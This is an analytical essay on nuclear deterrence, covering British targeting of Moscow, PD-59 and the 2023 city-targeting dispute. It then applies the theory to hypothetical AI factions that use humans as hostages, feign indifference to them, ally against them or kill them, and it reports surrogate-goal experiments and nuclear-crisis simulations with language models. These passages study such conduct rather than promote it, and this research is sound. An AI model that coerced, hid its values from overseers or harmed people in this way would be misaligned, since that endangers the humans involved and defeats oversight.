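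British officials assumed that the Soviet state was so centralised that its leaders would see losing Moscow as losing the state. The threat would also have worked on a leader who cared about the roughly eight million people living there, but even one who didn't would have lost the government, the party headquarters and much of the military command. The officials didn't have to decide which of these losses mattered most, only to assume that beating Britain wasn't worth all of them together.

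The criterion was expensive to meet because Moscow was the only Soviet city with a working missile defence. Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a programme that added decoys and tougher warheads to its missiles, and successive governments kept the programme from Parliament until 1980. Each improved missile carried fewer warheads, so Britain gave up some of its ability to hit other cities to be sure of hitting Moscow.

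In 1978 officials studying a replacement for Polaris set out alternatives that included destroying ten cities other than Moscow. The foreign secretary, David Owen, thought the prospect of about a million Soviet deaths would be enough to deter, and that submarines with cruise missiles could pose that threat more cheaply. His argument assumed that Soviet leaders would mind those deaths. Defenders of the Moscow criterion assumed only that the leaders would mind losing their capital, which made it safer against a leader indifferent to his people, though neither side had much evidence about what Soviet leaders valued. Margaret Thatcher's government chose Trident, and in a public paper of 1980 it described the British threat as one to "key aspects of Soviet state power".

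### Lives, control, forces and friends

Most rulers want to stay alive, so an adversary can threaten to kill the ruler, in principle without killing anyone else. The adversary must be able to find and reach the ruler in time. The threat fails against a ruler prepared to die for a cause, as Castro seems to have been in 1962. It also fails against a ruler who expects to die after giving in. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and rebels with NATO air support killed him in 2011. North Korean officials have repeatedly cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

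A ruler who would survive a war may still fear losing control of the country. Control depends on particular people and facilities, such as police headquarters, party offices and communication lines, and an enemy can destroy many of them. One version of this threat was to use American missiles to cut the regions of the Soviet Union off from one another, so that Moscow could no longer govern them. Brown called this an interesting idea in 1978 but added that nobody had established whether it was feasible. The United States would have needed to know which local officials would break away after losing contact with Moscow, which is much harder to learn than the location of a missile silo. People under nuclear attack might also rally to whatever government they had left.

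Military forces are easier to identify, and rulers value them partly because they protect against foreign enemies and often domestic ones. A ruler would also use them to seize a neighbour's province, so destroying them punishes the ruler and makes the conquest less likely to succeed. But a ruler who starts a war already expects to lose some forces. The ruler can also make them harder to destroy by digging silos deeper or putting missiles on trucks, and the 1978 review found that Soviet hardening of missile sites had badly eroded America's ability to destroy them.

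The case for threatening a ruler's inner circle rests on selectorate theory, which holds that rulers need a small group of supporters. Those supporters may have foreign bank accounts, businesses or children at universities abroad. In 1999 NATO bombed factories owned by associates of the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, during its campaign to get his forces out of Kosovo. He gave in after 78 days. By then Russia had stopped backing him and NATO governments were openly discussing a ground invasion, so it's hard to tell how much bombing the factories contributed.

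Since 2022, Western governments have seized yachts and frozen other assets belonging to rich Russians, but none of those Russians has changed Putin's policy. They may have had more to fear from him than from sanctions. A ruler can also compensate supporters for their losses, or replace them. Pressure on the inner circle works best when its members can remove the ruler and expect to keep their positions afterwards, which rulers who fear coups try to prevent.

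### Threatening a cause

Some people value a political aim more than their life, freedom or property. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2006) argues that a government can deter even these people by threatening that aim. The paper is about terrorist groups, which many American officials then considered impossible to deter because their members were willing to die.

Their argument relies on the fact that a group usually has several aims and cares about some more than others. Of the 42 organisations then on the State Department's list of foreign terrorist groups, most were to some degree more interested in a local conflict than in attacking the United States. Such a group might help al-Qaeda in return for money or training. The United States could threaten to intervene against it in the local conflict if it helped al-Qaeda, and offer to stay out if it didn't.

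Suppose the group values winning its local conflict at 50 and the help from al-Qaeda at 5. American intervention would cut its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, a loss of 10. If the group thinks cooperating with al-Qaeda is 60 percent likely to bring intervention, it expects to lose 6 and gain 5, so it will refuse, even though none of its members fears death.

Trager and Zagorcheva apply this to the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the southern Philippines. The American and Philippine governments accommodated some of its political goals and could withdraw what they had offered if the group worked with al-Qaeda or its regional ally, Jemaah Islamiah. The group signed a peace agreement with the Philippine government in 2014, and its chairman later led a new autonomous region. This fits the claim that the group cared most about its local aims, but its leaders may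 have had other reasons to avoid al-Qaeda.

An enemy that wants to keep fighting may also accept limits on how it fights. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest the conflict between Israel and Hezbollah in southern Lebanon as a possible example. In 1996 Israel bombarded the area so heavily that 400,000 people fled. Hezbollah kept firing rockets during the operation and later continued to attack Israeli soldiers in Lebanon. But the two sides ended that round of fighting with an understanding that neither would attack civilians. Hezbollah could accept this because it could still pursue its main aim of getting Israel out of Lebanon.

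A threat to a group's cause works only if the threatener would leave the cause some chance of success when the group complies. If the United States will attack a group whether or not it helps al-Qaeda, the group might as well help. If the two sides' preferences are exactly opposed, no bargain is possible, because there is no outcome that both prefer to fighting. Such threats can also fail because a movement's aims are often vague enough for its leaders to see a defeat as a step towards victory.

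Governments also have causes that an adversary can threaten. Someone who wanted to deter Mao could have threatened his plans for a powerful socialist China, whether or not he minded his own people dying. That threat would have been weaker once he convinced himself that a nuclear war would leave the whole world socialist.

### The dispute of 2023

The debate over threatening cities returned as China expanded its nuclear arsenal. In the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press proposed that the United States again threaten enemy cities, but only to deter the most extreme attacks.

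Lieber and Press began with the number of weapons each kind of threat requires. If the United States promises to retaliate only against military targets, it needs more warheads whenever China or Russia builds more silos. It also needs enough warheads left after a Russian attack to retaliate and still deter China. A threat to hit cities with a hundred large warheads requires far fewer weapons. They estimated that a total force of a thousand might guarantee that a hundred survived. Under their plan, the United States would keep its counterforce weapons for disarming a weak opponent such as North Korea and for answering limited attacks. It would threaten to hit Russian or Chinese cities if either country launched a massive attack on American cities.

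They called the existing policy a "costly fiction" because many military targets are inside cities, and destroying buried ones would spread fallout over a wide area. Millions of civilians would die even if planners classified every target as military.

Payne replied that threatening cities would be a weaker deterrent. He argued that authoritarian leaders most value their military power, political control and possibly their own lives, and treat the general population as instruments of the state. He added that an enemy is unlikely to believe that the United States would destroy the enemy's cities on behalf of an ally when it would probably lose its own in return. He also objected on moral and legal grounds, since the law of armed conflict forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. Payne is a former Pentagon official, and the National Institute for Public Policy, which published his reply, has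 long advocated counterforce. He and three other former officials also wrote a shorter version (Payne, Harvey and colleagues, 2023).

Payne cites a 2001 study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that wanted fewer nuclear weapons. The study estimated that 192 warheads aimed at Russian cities could cause nearly 60 million casualties, while about 1,300 aimed at military forces would cause 11 to 17 million. This difference undermines the claim that officially sparing cities saves almost nobody. The 1978 review supports Lieber and Press more, since it expected at least tens of millions of Soviet deaths from any large attack, even one on military forces. The toll depends heavily on which military targets the planners choose.

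Payne's evidence about what authoritarian leaders value is weaker than it looks. He shows that officials in both parties came to believe that Soviet leaders valued power above people, but not that this belief was correct. Brown's own review admitted uncertainty, and in 1979 two of Carter's most senior advisers believed the opposite. Even if leaders do treat people as instruments, they lose something when those people die.

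Lieber and Press hardly discuss what Chinese or Russian leaders value. Like McNamara, they assume that destroying cities would be a terrible punishment. This assumption matters less than it might, because a hundred warheads aimed at Russian cities would presumably destroy Moscow, and with it much of what Payne says the leaders care about. Their plan would be a poor way to deter a leader indifferent to the population only if that leader could first move the government and the army somewhere safe.

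Payne's point about credibility is strongest for limited attacks and for attacks on allies. Lieber and Press mostly avoid this problem by proposing to threaten cities only in response to a massive attack, when an American president would have few cities left to protect. Payne concedes that threatening cities may require fewer nuclear weapons, but he expects the United States to spend more on conventional forces as a result. He also doubts American restraint would slow China's or Russia's buildup. The two sides disagree as much about arms races and law as about what a ruler would hate to lose.

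### When the target is the leadership

A leader who expects to die in the opening minutes of a war may decide to strike first. When newspapers reported on PD-59, Marshall Shulman, the State Department's main adviser on Soviet affairs, warned that stressing leadership targets could only make Soviet leaders feel more vulnerable.

The danger comes mostly from how the enemy would attack. Suppose a leader would lose 50 if the enemy struck first, but only 30 if the leader struck first and destroyed some of the enemy's missiles. Waiting is better unless the leader thinks the chance of an attack is above 60 percent. If the enemy threatens more of what the leader values, so that the losses become 100 and 60, the threshold is still 60 percent. But if the enemy deploys missiles that can reach the leader's bunker within minutes, the leader may think an attack is more likely, and a threat meant to deter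 could provoke a war. Trager and Zagorcheva note that extra nuclear weapons of any kind can create the same assurance problem as a reputation for madness.

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders worried about an attack that would kill them. The United States was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet leaders believed these could reach Moscow in roughly ten minutes. Soviet engineers developed a system called Perimeter, which went into service in 1985. Officers in a protected bunker could use it to order retaliation if the leaders had authorised this in advance, contact with them had broken off and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. This gave the leaders less reason to launch in a hurry, but it also meant that killing them wouldn't prevent retaliation. In 2022, several years after South Korea announced plans to target the North's leadership, North Korea passed a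 law providing for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system.

American planners responded similarly to their own vulnerability. PD-59 included an option to launch missiles on warning of an attack, before any enemy warhead had landed. Brown wanted this option, though White House staff called it "operationally a very dangerous thing".

Payne answers that the United States has openly threatened military and leadership targets for decades, with little or no sign that this made war more likely. That record is reassuring, but nobody knows how close frightened leaders came to launching an attack, and Payne accepts that the record doesn't prove the policy is safe.

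Killing the leaders could also leave nobody able to end the war. In 1980 Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked, "Who would be there to turn off the war if we nuked Soviet command ..." PD-59 partly addressed this by allowing a president to hold back attacks on the political control system. The leaders would then have a reason to stop, because they would still have something to lose. But the president was also meant to hit military command posts early, and a surviving leader would need those posts to tell the army to stop firing. British planners had less reason to worry about who would end the war, because they expected to use their missiles only after Britain had suffered a catastrophe.

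Bunkers weaken the threat to a leader's life. A 2005 report by America's National Academies found that a warhead that burrows a few metres into the ground before exploding can destroy a deeply buried bunker with one fifteenth to one twenty-fifth of the explosive power needed at the surface. It would still throw up a great deal of fallout. The report estimated that an attack on a bunker in or near a city could cause anything from thousands of casualties to more than a million. Threatening a leader in a bunker may therefore mean threatening the people nearby too. But a bunker can't protect everything a leader values, and one who survives underground for a month may come out to find that the army and the state are gone.

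The hardest problem is that outsiders may be wrong about what a leader values. PD-59 relied on the idea that the Soviet Union believed it could win a nuclear war. Shulman doubted this at the time, and pointed out that Soviet officials who read American military writing could easily conclude the same about the United States. The National Security Archive notes later research suggesting that the Soviet military had no working definition of victory and little confidence that the country would survive. Threatening several things at once hedges against this kind of mistake, and the British did so by choosing a city that contained almost everything. But every extra target requires more weapons, and may give the other side another reason to fear a surprise attack.

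### Making the attack fail

Deterrence by denial avoids much of the guesswork about what a leader values because it lowers an attack's chance of success. Suppose a ruler values a province at 10, and invading it would use up forces worth 2 whether or not the invasion succeeds. With an 80 percent chance of success, the invasion is worth 8 − 2, or 6, so the ruler invades. If the neighbour strengthens its defences until the chance of success is 10 percent, the invasion is worth 1 − 2, a loss of 1, so the ruler does not invade. Neither result depends on how much the ruler cares about anyone's death.

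The defender needs a rough idea of how much the ruler wants the province, but doesn't need to know the ruler's value weight. A ruler who values the province at 50 would still invade with a 10 percent chance of success, and the defender would have to push the chance below 4 percent to deter them. If the ruler loses nothing by trying, even a tiny chance is worth taking, and denial won't deter them. The defences can still defeat the invasion, which is an advantage over punishment, since a threat of punishment that fails to deter can only be carried out.

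Threats of denial are also easier to believe. An enemy may doubt that the United States would sacrifice Los Angeles to defend Taipei, but it has little reason to doubt that the Taiwanese would fire missiles at ships carrying an invading army. Even if the rulers in Beijing placed little value on their soldiers' lives, they would need those soldiers alive to occupy Taiwan. This fits Pape's finding that bombing worked mainly through denial.

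PD-59 was partly a policy of denial, since Carter wanted Soviet leaders to see that they couldn't win. But to make victory impossible on any plausible definition, the United States still had to guess what Soviet leaders would count as victory. If they had been content to rule over ruins so long as the United States was worse off, no defence of Western Europe would have been enough to deny them victory.

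The main drawback of denial is its cost. A defender has to be ready everywhere the enemy might attack, while the same missiles can threaten punishment for attacks in many places. Defending against nuclear missiles is extremely expensive because one warhead that gets through can destroy a city. In May 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors that could stop just one or two missiles from a country like North Korea would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years. Russia has hundreds of such missiles and could add more. A defence that worked might also make its owner more willing to take risks, as Powell found, and might give an opponent a reason to strike before it was finished.

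Denial works best against threats of conquest, because a conqueror has to take territory and hold it. It is much less useful against someone who only wants to destroy, since a few missiles may be enough.

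## Humans as hostages between AI systems when one side is indifferent

Nobody has observed a conflict between AI systems in which humans are the hostages, and AI systems may never become opponents that could fight one. But the reasoning about governments and their populations requires a decision-maker, human or not, that weighs consequences, and people whom another party can harm.

An AI faction is one or more AI systems acting together for shared goals against other AI systems. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, describes forms such a group could take, including one very powerful system, many identical copies of a system, or a union of different systems. AI systems could pool money in digital currencies, choose plans through online polls and use cyberattacks to punish members that defy the group. The paper is about AI systems fighting humanity, but rival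 groups of AI systems could organise in the same ways.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) warns that advanced AI might lead to new forms of coercion and extortion. A threat could target humans directly, for example by exposing their secrets, or an AI system that works for them, for example by hacking it to cut off its resources. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann considers an AI system that controls valuable resources and has learned to respect human preferences. Other AI systems might extort it by threatening to violate those preferences, for instance by killing people.

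The deterrence inequality also applies to AI factions, for which direct loss covers hardware, copies, and control over money and machines. A threat to harm humans can influence a faction only if the faction values or needs them.

### Which factions would mind

If both AI factions value the same people, a threat to kill them is hard to believe, because the faction that carried it out would also lose people it values. In the Cold War, each government mainly valued its own citizens, so it could destroy the other's without losing what it cared about. AI factions would be in the same position if each cared about different people, such as the citizens of the country that built it. Both groups would then be hostages, and each faction would have a reason to hold back.

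If neither faction values or needs humans, threatening to harm people achieves nothing, as with Schelling's empty vehicle. People would still be in danger. Goldstein points out that data centres may be in cities, so an attack on a rival's computers could kill everyone nearby, and neither faction would count those deaths as a reason not to attack.

A faction might also need human labour without caring about anyone. A threat against its workers can then deter it, but the threat weakens as machines replace them. Suppose the faction relies on a million technicians to run its power stations and chip factories, and values their work at 80. A 30 percent chance of losing them is an expected loss of 24, enough to make it give up a prize worth 20. It would give up nothing to avoid the same chance of losing the rest of humanity. Once robots can do half of the technicians' work, the value of the technicians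 falls to 40 and the expected loss to 12, so the faction keeps the prize.

### When only one faction cares

Suppose AI systems A and B both want a supply of electricity that is worth 20 to each. If a certain group of humans were harmed, A would lose 100 and B would lose nothing. B threatens to harm them unless A gives up the electricity, and A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B would do it. If A refuses, its expected loss is 30, which is more than the 20 it would lose by giving up the electricity, so A yields. If A makes the same threat, B would lose nothing if A carried it out. B would also have little reason to believe the threat, since A would be threatening people A itself values.

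A does better by threatening hardware that B values at 80.

| Threat | Loss to the other faction if carried out | Expected loss at 30% | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| B threatens the humans | 100 | 30 | A yields |
| A threatens the humans | 0 | 0 | B refuses |
| A threatens B's hardware | 80 | 24 | B yields |

The table treats each threat separately, but B could answer the threat to its hardware by repeating its own threat. Suppose that if neither yields, each runs a risk of a war in which both threats are carried out and neither gets the electricity. A's critical risk is 20/120, or about 17 percent, and B's is 20/100, or 20 percent, so B can still hold out slightly longer. To gain the advantage, A would have to find targets worth more than 100 to B, and even more than that if the war also endangered A's own hardware.

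A may not believe B's threat either. Once A has refused, harming the humans won't get B the electricity, and it may use up weapons or provoke other factions. B might still harm them to establish a reputation, or because it had committed itself in advance. If A puts the chance that B will follow through below 20 percent, it should refuse.

Hostages can also protect B's hardware. Suppose B's main data centre is in a city, and a strike on it would kill people whose deaths A would count as a loss of 30. B may doubt that A would strike, and it will refuse to yield if it thinks the chance of a strike is below 25 percent. An indifferent faction would therefore have a reason to build its data centres in crowded places, much as Genghis Khan drove captives ahead of his army.

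### Why B would keep the hostages alive

B can use the humans against A only while they are alive. Suppose keeping them alive takes land and energy that B values at 2, and B expects one dispute with A over something it values at 20. B then benefits from keeping them alive if the threat has more than a 10 percent chance of working. If B destroys A, or A stops responding to threats, B loses this reason to keep them alive and can free the land and energy by letting them die. The humans might therefore be in more danger after B's victory than during the conflict.

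If B carried out a threat, it would do better to harm some hostages and keep the rest, because killing them all at once would leave it without leverage next time. A's concern for the hostages could then expose people to repeated small attacks instead of one massacre.

If A were also indifferent, B would have no reason to threaten the humans, but the humans would lose the only side willing to defend them or make concessions for their sake. A could instead try to hide its concern by feigning indifference, as some leaders have, but it would then have to avoid visibly protecting anyone.

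A might instead pay B to leave people alone. Whether that is extortion depends on what B would have done without the prospect of payment. If B wanted to clear a city to build solar panels, paying it to build elsewhere is a trade that benefits both. If B threatened the city only because A cared about it, paying rewards the threat and encourages more. Baumann expects AI systems to find it quite difficult to tell trade from extortion.

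### What humans are worth to an AI that doesn't care about them

An indifferent faction that needs human labour has its own reason to keep people alive. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson (2025), models AI systems that are far more capable than humans and give human welfare zero weight, but want something people produce. His example is zinc for a machine that makes paperclips.

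In the version with rival AI systems, each controls an area, and no human government can punish any of them. An AI can steal all the zinc in its area, or skim, which means taking only part of it. If it steals everything, people move some of their production to a rival's area. Skimming pays when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what the AI gets by stealing everything in the first period, s is what it gets in each later period after people have left, and T is what it gets each period by skimming. The discount factor, δ, is how much the AI values income one period from now relative to the same income now. If S is 100, s is 40 and T is 60, the AI skims as long as δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects AI systems to be patient because they can make backups and have no natural lifespan.

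If people have nowhere to flee, perhaps because the AI systems collude or one dominates the rest, the same inequality applies for a different reason. People who lose everything have less incentive or ability to produce more, so a patient AI would tax them rather than take everything. Thompson also considers an AI that gets only one opportunity to take anything. People could then produce just enough to live on, and the AI would have to pay in advance if it wanted more. In Thompson's phrase, "humanity holds its future production hostage".

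The future income from its workers gives an indifferent AI a reason not to plunder them, but it also gives a rival a reason to threaten them. An endless income of 60 per period is worth 180 today with a discount factor of two thirds, and 600 with a discount factor of 0.9. So the more patient an AI is, the safer its workers are from it, and the more a rival can gain by threatening to kill them.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that humans stay useful. Thompson argues that even an AI that was better than people at mining zinc might leave the work to them and save its computing power for harder problems. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which explains why a surgeon who types quickly might still hire a typist. But the principle doesn't guarantee that people would produce enough to justify the land and energy they use. If robots could produce more with the same land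 and energy, the AI might replace people altogether, a choice Thompson's model leaves out. He suggests that if an AI needed nothing from humans, they could bribe it to limit the harm it does them, but it isn't clear what they could offer.

An AI might also spare people because it cares about them slightly. If it came to control the resources of many star systems, keeping humanity alive might take less than a billionth of them. But an agent with a slight preference doesn't always devote even a small share of its resources to satisfying it. Someone who likes one wine a little and another a lot may spend everything on the second. An AI might similarly use Earth for something it valued more, even if, all else equal, it would prefer that humans survive. It might also kill people while they could still sabotage it or build a competitor.

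In a conflict, a faction that cares only slightly about humans has one advantage: it could use a few resources to look after them without giving its rivals much reason to threaten them. Suppose it values the survival of all humans at 0.5. It would give up as much as 0.5 to keep them alive, but a 30 percent chance of losing them is an expected loss of only 0.15, so it would never give up a resource worth 20 for them.

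### Refusing, defending and threatening the machines

A could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats against humans. If B believed this, it would have nothing to gain by threatening them. But B might not believe it. Suppose that without the policy there is an 80 percent chance that B makes a threat and A hands over 20, an average loss of 16. With the policy, B carries out half of its threats, so A loses an average of 50 per threat made. The policy helps only if it reduces the chance of a threat below 32 percent.

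Baumann adds that a threatener might punish such a policy to discourage others from adopting it, and the punishment would fall on the people A wanted to protect. He still thinks firm refusal might be valuable. The worst case is that B commits to carrying out its threats before it learns that A has committed to refusing them.

Deterrence by denial avoids that clash. If shelters, medicines and better defences halve the harm that B can do, A's expected loss from the threat is 15, and A can keep the electricity. But defending people may be harder than attacking them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that attackers have large advantages with biological weapons and in cyberattacks on power grids and water systems. An engineered germ could spread faster than scientists could develop a cure, and flaws in the software that runs power and water systems can go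 unrepaired for years. Since germs don't infect computers, an AI faction could release one without endangering itself, though it might lose workers it needed.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), that threatens AI projects instead of people. If one government came close to building an AI that could dominate the world, its rivals would threaten to disable the project through covert sabotage, cyberattacks or physical attacks. This is partly deterrence by denial, because a disabled project can't succeed. The proposal is meant for governments, but the same reasoning applies to A's threat against B's hardware.

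*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learn to protect their projects from hacking and sabotage, rivals would have only missile attacks left to threaten, which would make the situation dangerously unstable. A would also face the problem that missiles aimed at data centres in cities would kill people it wanted to save.

Goldstein suggests making such threats more precise with published price lists, an idea he takes from a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard. A list might match each human city with a cluster of computers that would be destroyed if the city were attacked. Goldstein has in mind a war between humans and AI systems, but A could publish a list for B. B would then know what it would lose by harming people, as long as A could reach the computers and B valued them.

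### Surrogate goals

Threatening B's hardware may deter B, but if deterrence fails, people still die. Surrogate goals are meant to make that failure less harmful. A surrogate goal is an added goal, harmless if frustrated, meant to draw threats away from what an agent's principal (the person or group it acts for) cares about.

In Baumann's example, an agent comes to care strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Suppose A considers such a sphere as bad as harm to the humans, a loss of 100. If B loses no more by making the sphere than by harming people, it can threaten to make one instead. A 30 percent chance of a sphere is an expected loss of 30 for A, so A gives up the electricity as before. If A refuses and B carries out the threat, B makes a useless metal sphere and nobody dies.

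An indifferent opponent should be easier to divert than a hostile one. B is indifferent between harming humans and making spheres, so a small advantage should make it switch. A faction that wanted people dead, or wanted their land, would still have a reason to attack them.

The surrogate goal has to be separate from the original one. If A chose "prevent murder", B could frustrate both goals with a single killing. B might also threaten the humans and the sphere together to put more pressure on A. Baumann suggests making A's loss grow with the size of the sphere, so that B can increase the pressure by threatening a bigger sphere instead.

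The surrogate threat should also be about as easy to make as the original. If making spheres is much easier than attacking people, B will make more threats and take more of A's resources. If it is much harder, B will go back to threatening people. A also shouldn't waste effort preventing spheres when nobody is threatening it, so the goal might become active only in response to a threat.

### Tests on language models

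In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues describe what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an ordinary threat.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant, while the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas, to check that the models hadn't just learned to give in to everything.

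The researchers compared four methods:

- A written instruction explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it answered ordinary ones. The researchers used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then had it rewrite the scenario with the matching ordinary threat, and finally asked for a response to the rewritten version.
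- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model with extra training in the rewriting.

Each of the three steps began with a blank context, so the model making the decision had no information that the original threat was harmless. With that information, it might have been less likely to give in, and the surrogate goal would then have failed.

The researchers sampled 20 responses to each scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step procedure was nearly as close, and the written instruction did much worse. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, which left usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

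They also tested whether the models had started protecting money when nobody was making threats, using 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for some other reason, such as a bush fire. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The written instruction changed them by a little over 5 points if the model could reason before answering and by more than 10 if it couldn't. The instruction also made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse on standard tests, apparently because it refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores didn't fall. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure because it had the fewest side effects.

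These results show that developers can make a model treat two kinds of threat almost alike in simple situations. They are much weaker evidence about extortion between AI factions. The threats concerned money and business, and the models were several generations old when the paper appeared. The basic instructions also had to be adjusted because in early trials some models never gave in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. Most importantly, the experiments tested only the target of the threat. Nobody on the other side chose whether to burn the money or spread the rumours, so the experiments don't show that a surrogate goal would draw threats away from what it is meant to protect.

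### Why B might threaten the humans anyway

A surrogate goal fails if B doesn't believe that A holds it. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that observers learn what an agent values largely from what it spends effort on. If A protects people every day and never does anything about platinum spheres, B will conclude that A cares about people. A could prove its sincerity by spending resources to prevent spheres, but that would be wasteful. Baumann prefers to build AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect.

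B may also know things that A doesn't. For example, it might have weapons ready that make harming people much easier than A expects, and so prefer to threaten people rather than the surrogate goal. A could encourage B to switch by giving in slightly more readily to surrogate threats, but the more readily it gives in, the more resources it is likely to lose. Oesterheld and colleagues also mention making the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats against the original goal. That could backfire if B threatened the humans anyway.

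Even if B did switch, both factions' behaviour could change over time. B might make threats it wouldn't otherwise have risked, since carrying one out would no longer start a war over dead humans. A might notice that ignoring these threats never hurts anyone and start ignoring them. B would then have a reason to threaten people again. A surrogate goal works only while A treats it as seriously as the real one, and A could be tempted to drop it or to protect it with another surrogate. Baumann suggests that A could commit itself to keeping the surrogate goal, but he admits it's unclear how.

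### Where the comparison with states fails

Even a callous ruler usually needs a population, but an AI faction might not need humans. Humans also would not belong to the faction the way citizens belong to a state. Two rival factions might be able to harm the same people, and the indifferent one, B, could threaten people under its own control because the other, A, cared about them.

Countries at war sometimes spare each other's civilians because each can retaliate against the other's. Goldstein worries that this restraint would be missing from a war between humans and AI systems, since there may be no AI civilians to spare. Two AI factions would both have hardware, so they could agree to spare each other's data centres. That agreement might not protect humans, especially if only one faction wanted to include them.

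Humans could also act for themselves, since they might still control weapons, power supplies or the data centres on which the factions depend. They might try to play the factions off against each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares them to a tribe that tries this with two colonial powers. The powers hate each other, but they talk to each other far more often than to the tribe, so each can offer the other a better deal than the tribe can, and they end up dividing the territory. The essay assumes that none of the AI systems care about humans. One reader replied that AI systems with some concern for people would form their own coalition, and the others would ally against it. That would bring back the one-sided conflict between A and B.

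An AI faction is harder to threaten with direct loss than a ruler with one life, because it can store copies of itself in many places. If B had copies elsewhere, it might value the data centre at only 30 instead of 80. A 30 percent chance of losing it would then be an expected loss of 9, and A would have to be at least 67 percent likely to carry out the threat before B would give up the electricity. But a stored copy can't do anything without a computer to run on, so A could still threaten B's total supply of computing power.

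AI systems might also be able to change what they value. A could escape extortion by ceasing to care about humans, much as an indifferent leader is immune to threats against cities. But A would have to make that decision while it still cared about humans, when leaving them without a defender could seem a terrible loss. It might make the change only if it expected B to leave them alone afterwards.

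Two AI factions might even settle their dispute by merging, which human rulers can't do. In the essay on AI alliances, hypothetical factions build a successor whose values are a weighted sum of their own. If A valued the humans' survival at 100, B valued it at 0 and both had equal weight, the successor would value it at 50. It would spare the humans unless that meant giving up something it valued more.

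All these possibilities depend on AI systems being able to verify each other's values. Baumann suggests that one AI might run a faithful simulation of another, which would make it much harder to feign indifference. But Goldstein notes that present AI systems are very hard to interpret, because their behaviour comes from training rather than from plans written by a programmer. Nobody can yet look inside such a system and read how much it values something, so researchers have to estimate this from what the system says and does, as outsiders had to do with Mao.

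## What tests of AI models show about threats and human lives

Researchers have had language models play leaders in nuclear crises, advise real governments on nuclear weapons and choose which lives to save. The results are only weak evidence about conflicts in which only one side cares about the hostages, because none of the researchers varied how much each side cared about them. The models tested also came out before mid-2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

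### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. (This Payne is not the former Pentagon official who argued against threatening cities.)

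On each turn, both leaders announced an intended action and privately chose their actual one. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the scoring did not penalise civilian deaths. The scoring therefore set both the value weight, w, and the instrumental value, k, in the deterrence inequality to zero. Any reluctance to lose people had to come from the models or from the story in their instructions.

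At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Payne counted 28 turns on which a model used nuclear weapons and the opponent had another turn to respond. The opponent de-escalated after only 4 of them, or 14 percent. Elsewhere he gives 18 percent for what seems to be the same threshold, so the exact figure is uncertain.

This count doesn't quite show that nuclear threats fail to deter. It leaves out strikes that ended the game, which may have been the most effective. It also starts only after a model has used nuclear weapons, when deterrence has already failed. Conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that") are closer to what governments rely on. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of 285 such threats, but without knowing how often they de-escalated when they weren't threatened, it is impossible to tell whether the threats helped.

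No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return to the starting positions, which made up about 7 percent of all choices. The instructions made yielding look terrible, so these results don't necessarily show indifference to what a nuclear war would do to the country. In one scenario, allies would defect from a leader who backed down. In another, defeat meant prison or execution for the leaders and subjugation for their people. A leader who expects such consequences from yielding has a high critical risk even if they care a great deal about the population.

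GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons much more often when yielding would do it more harm. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games and never beat another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won three quarters of the time. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, when it was behind, it wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". The deadline had removed its chance to recover later, which seems a more likely reason for the change than less concern about people. Payne points out that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may explain part of the change.

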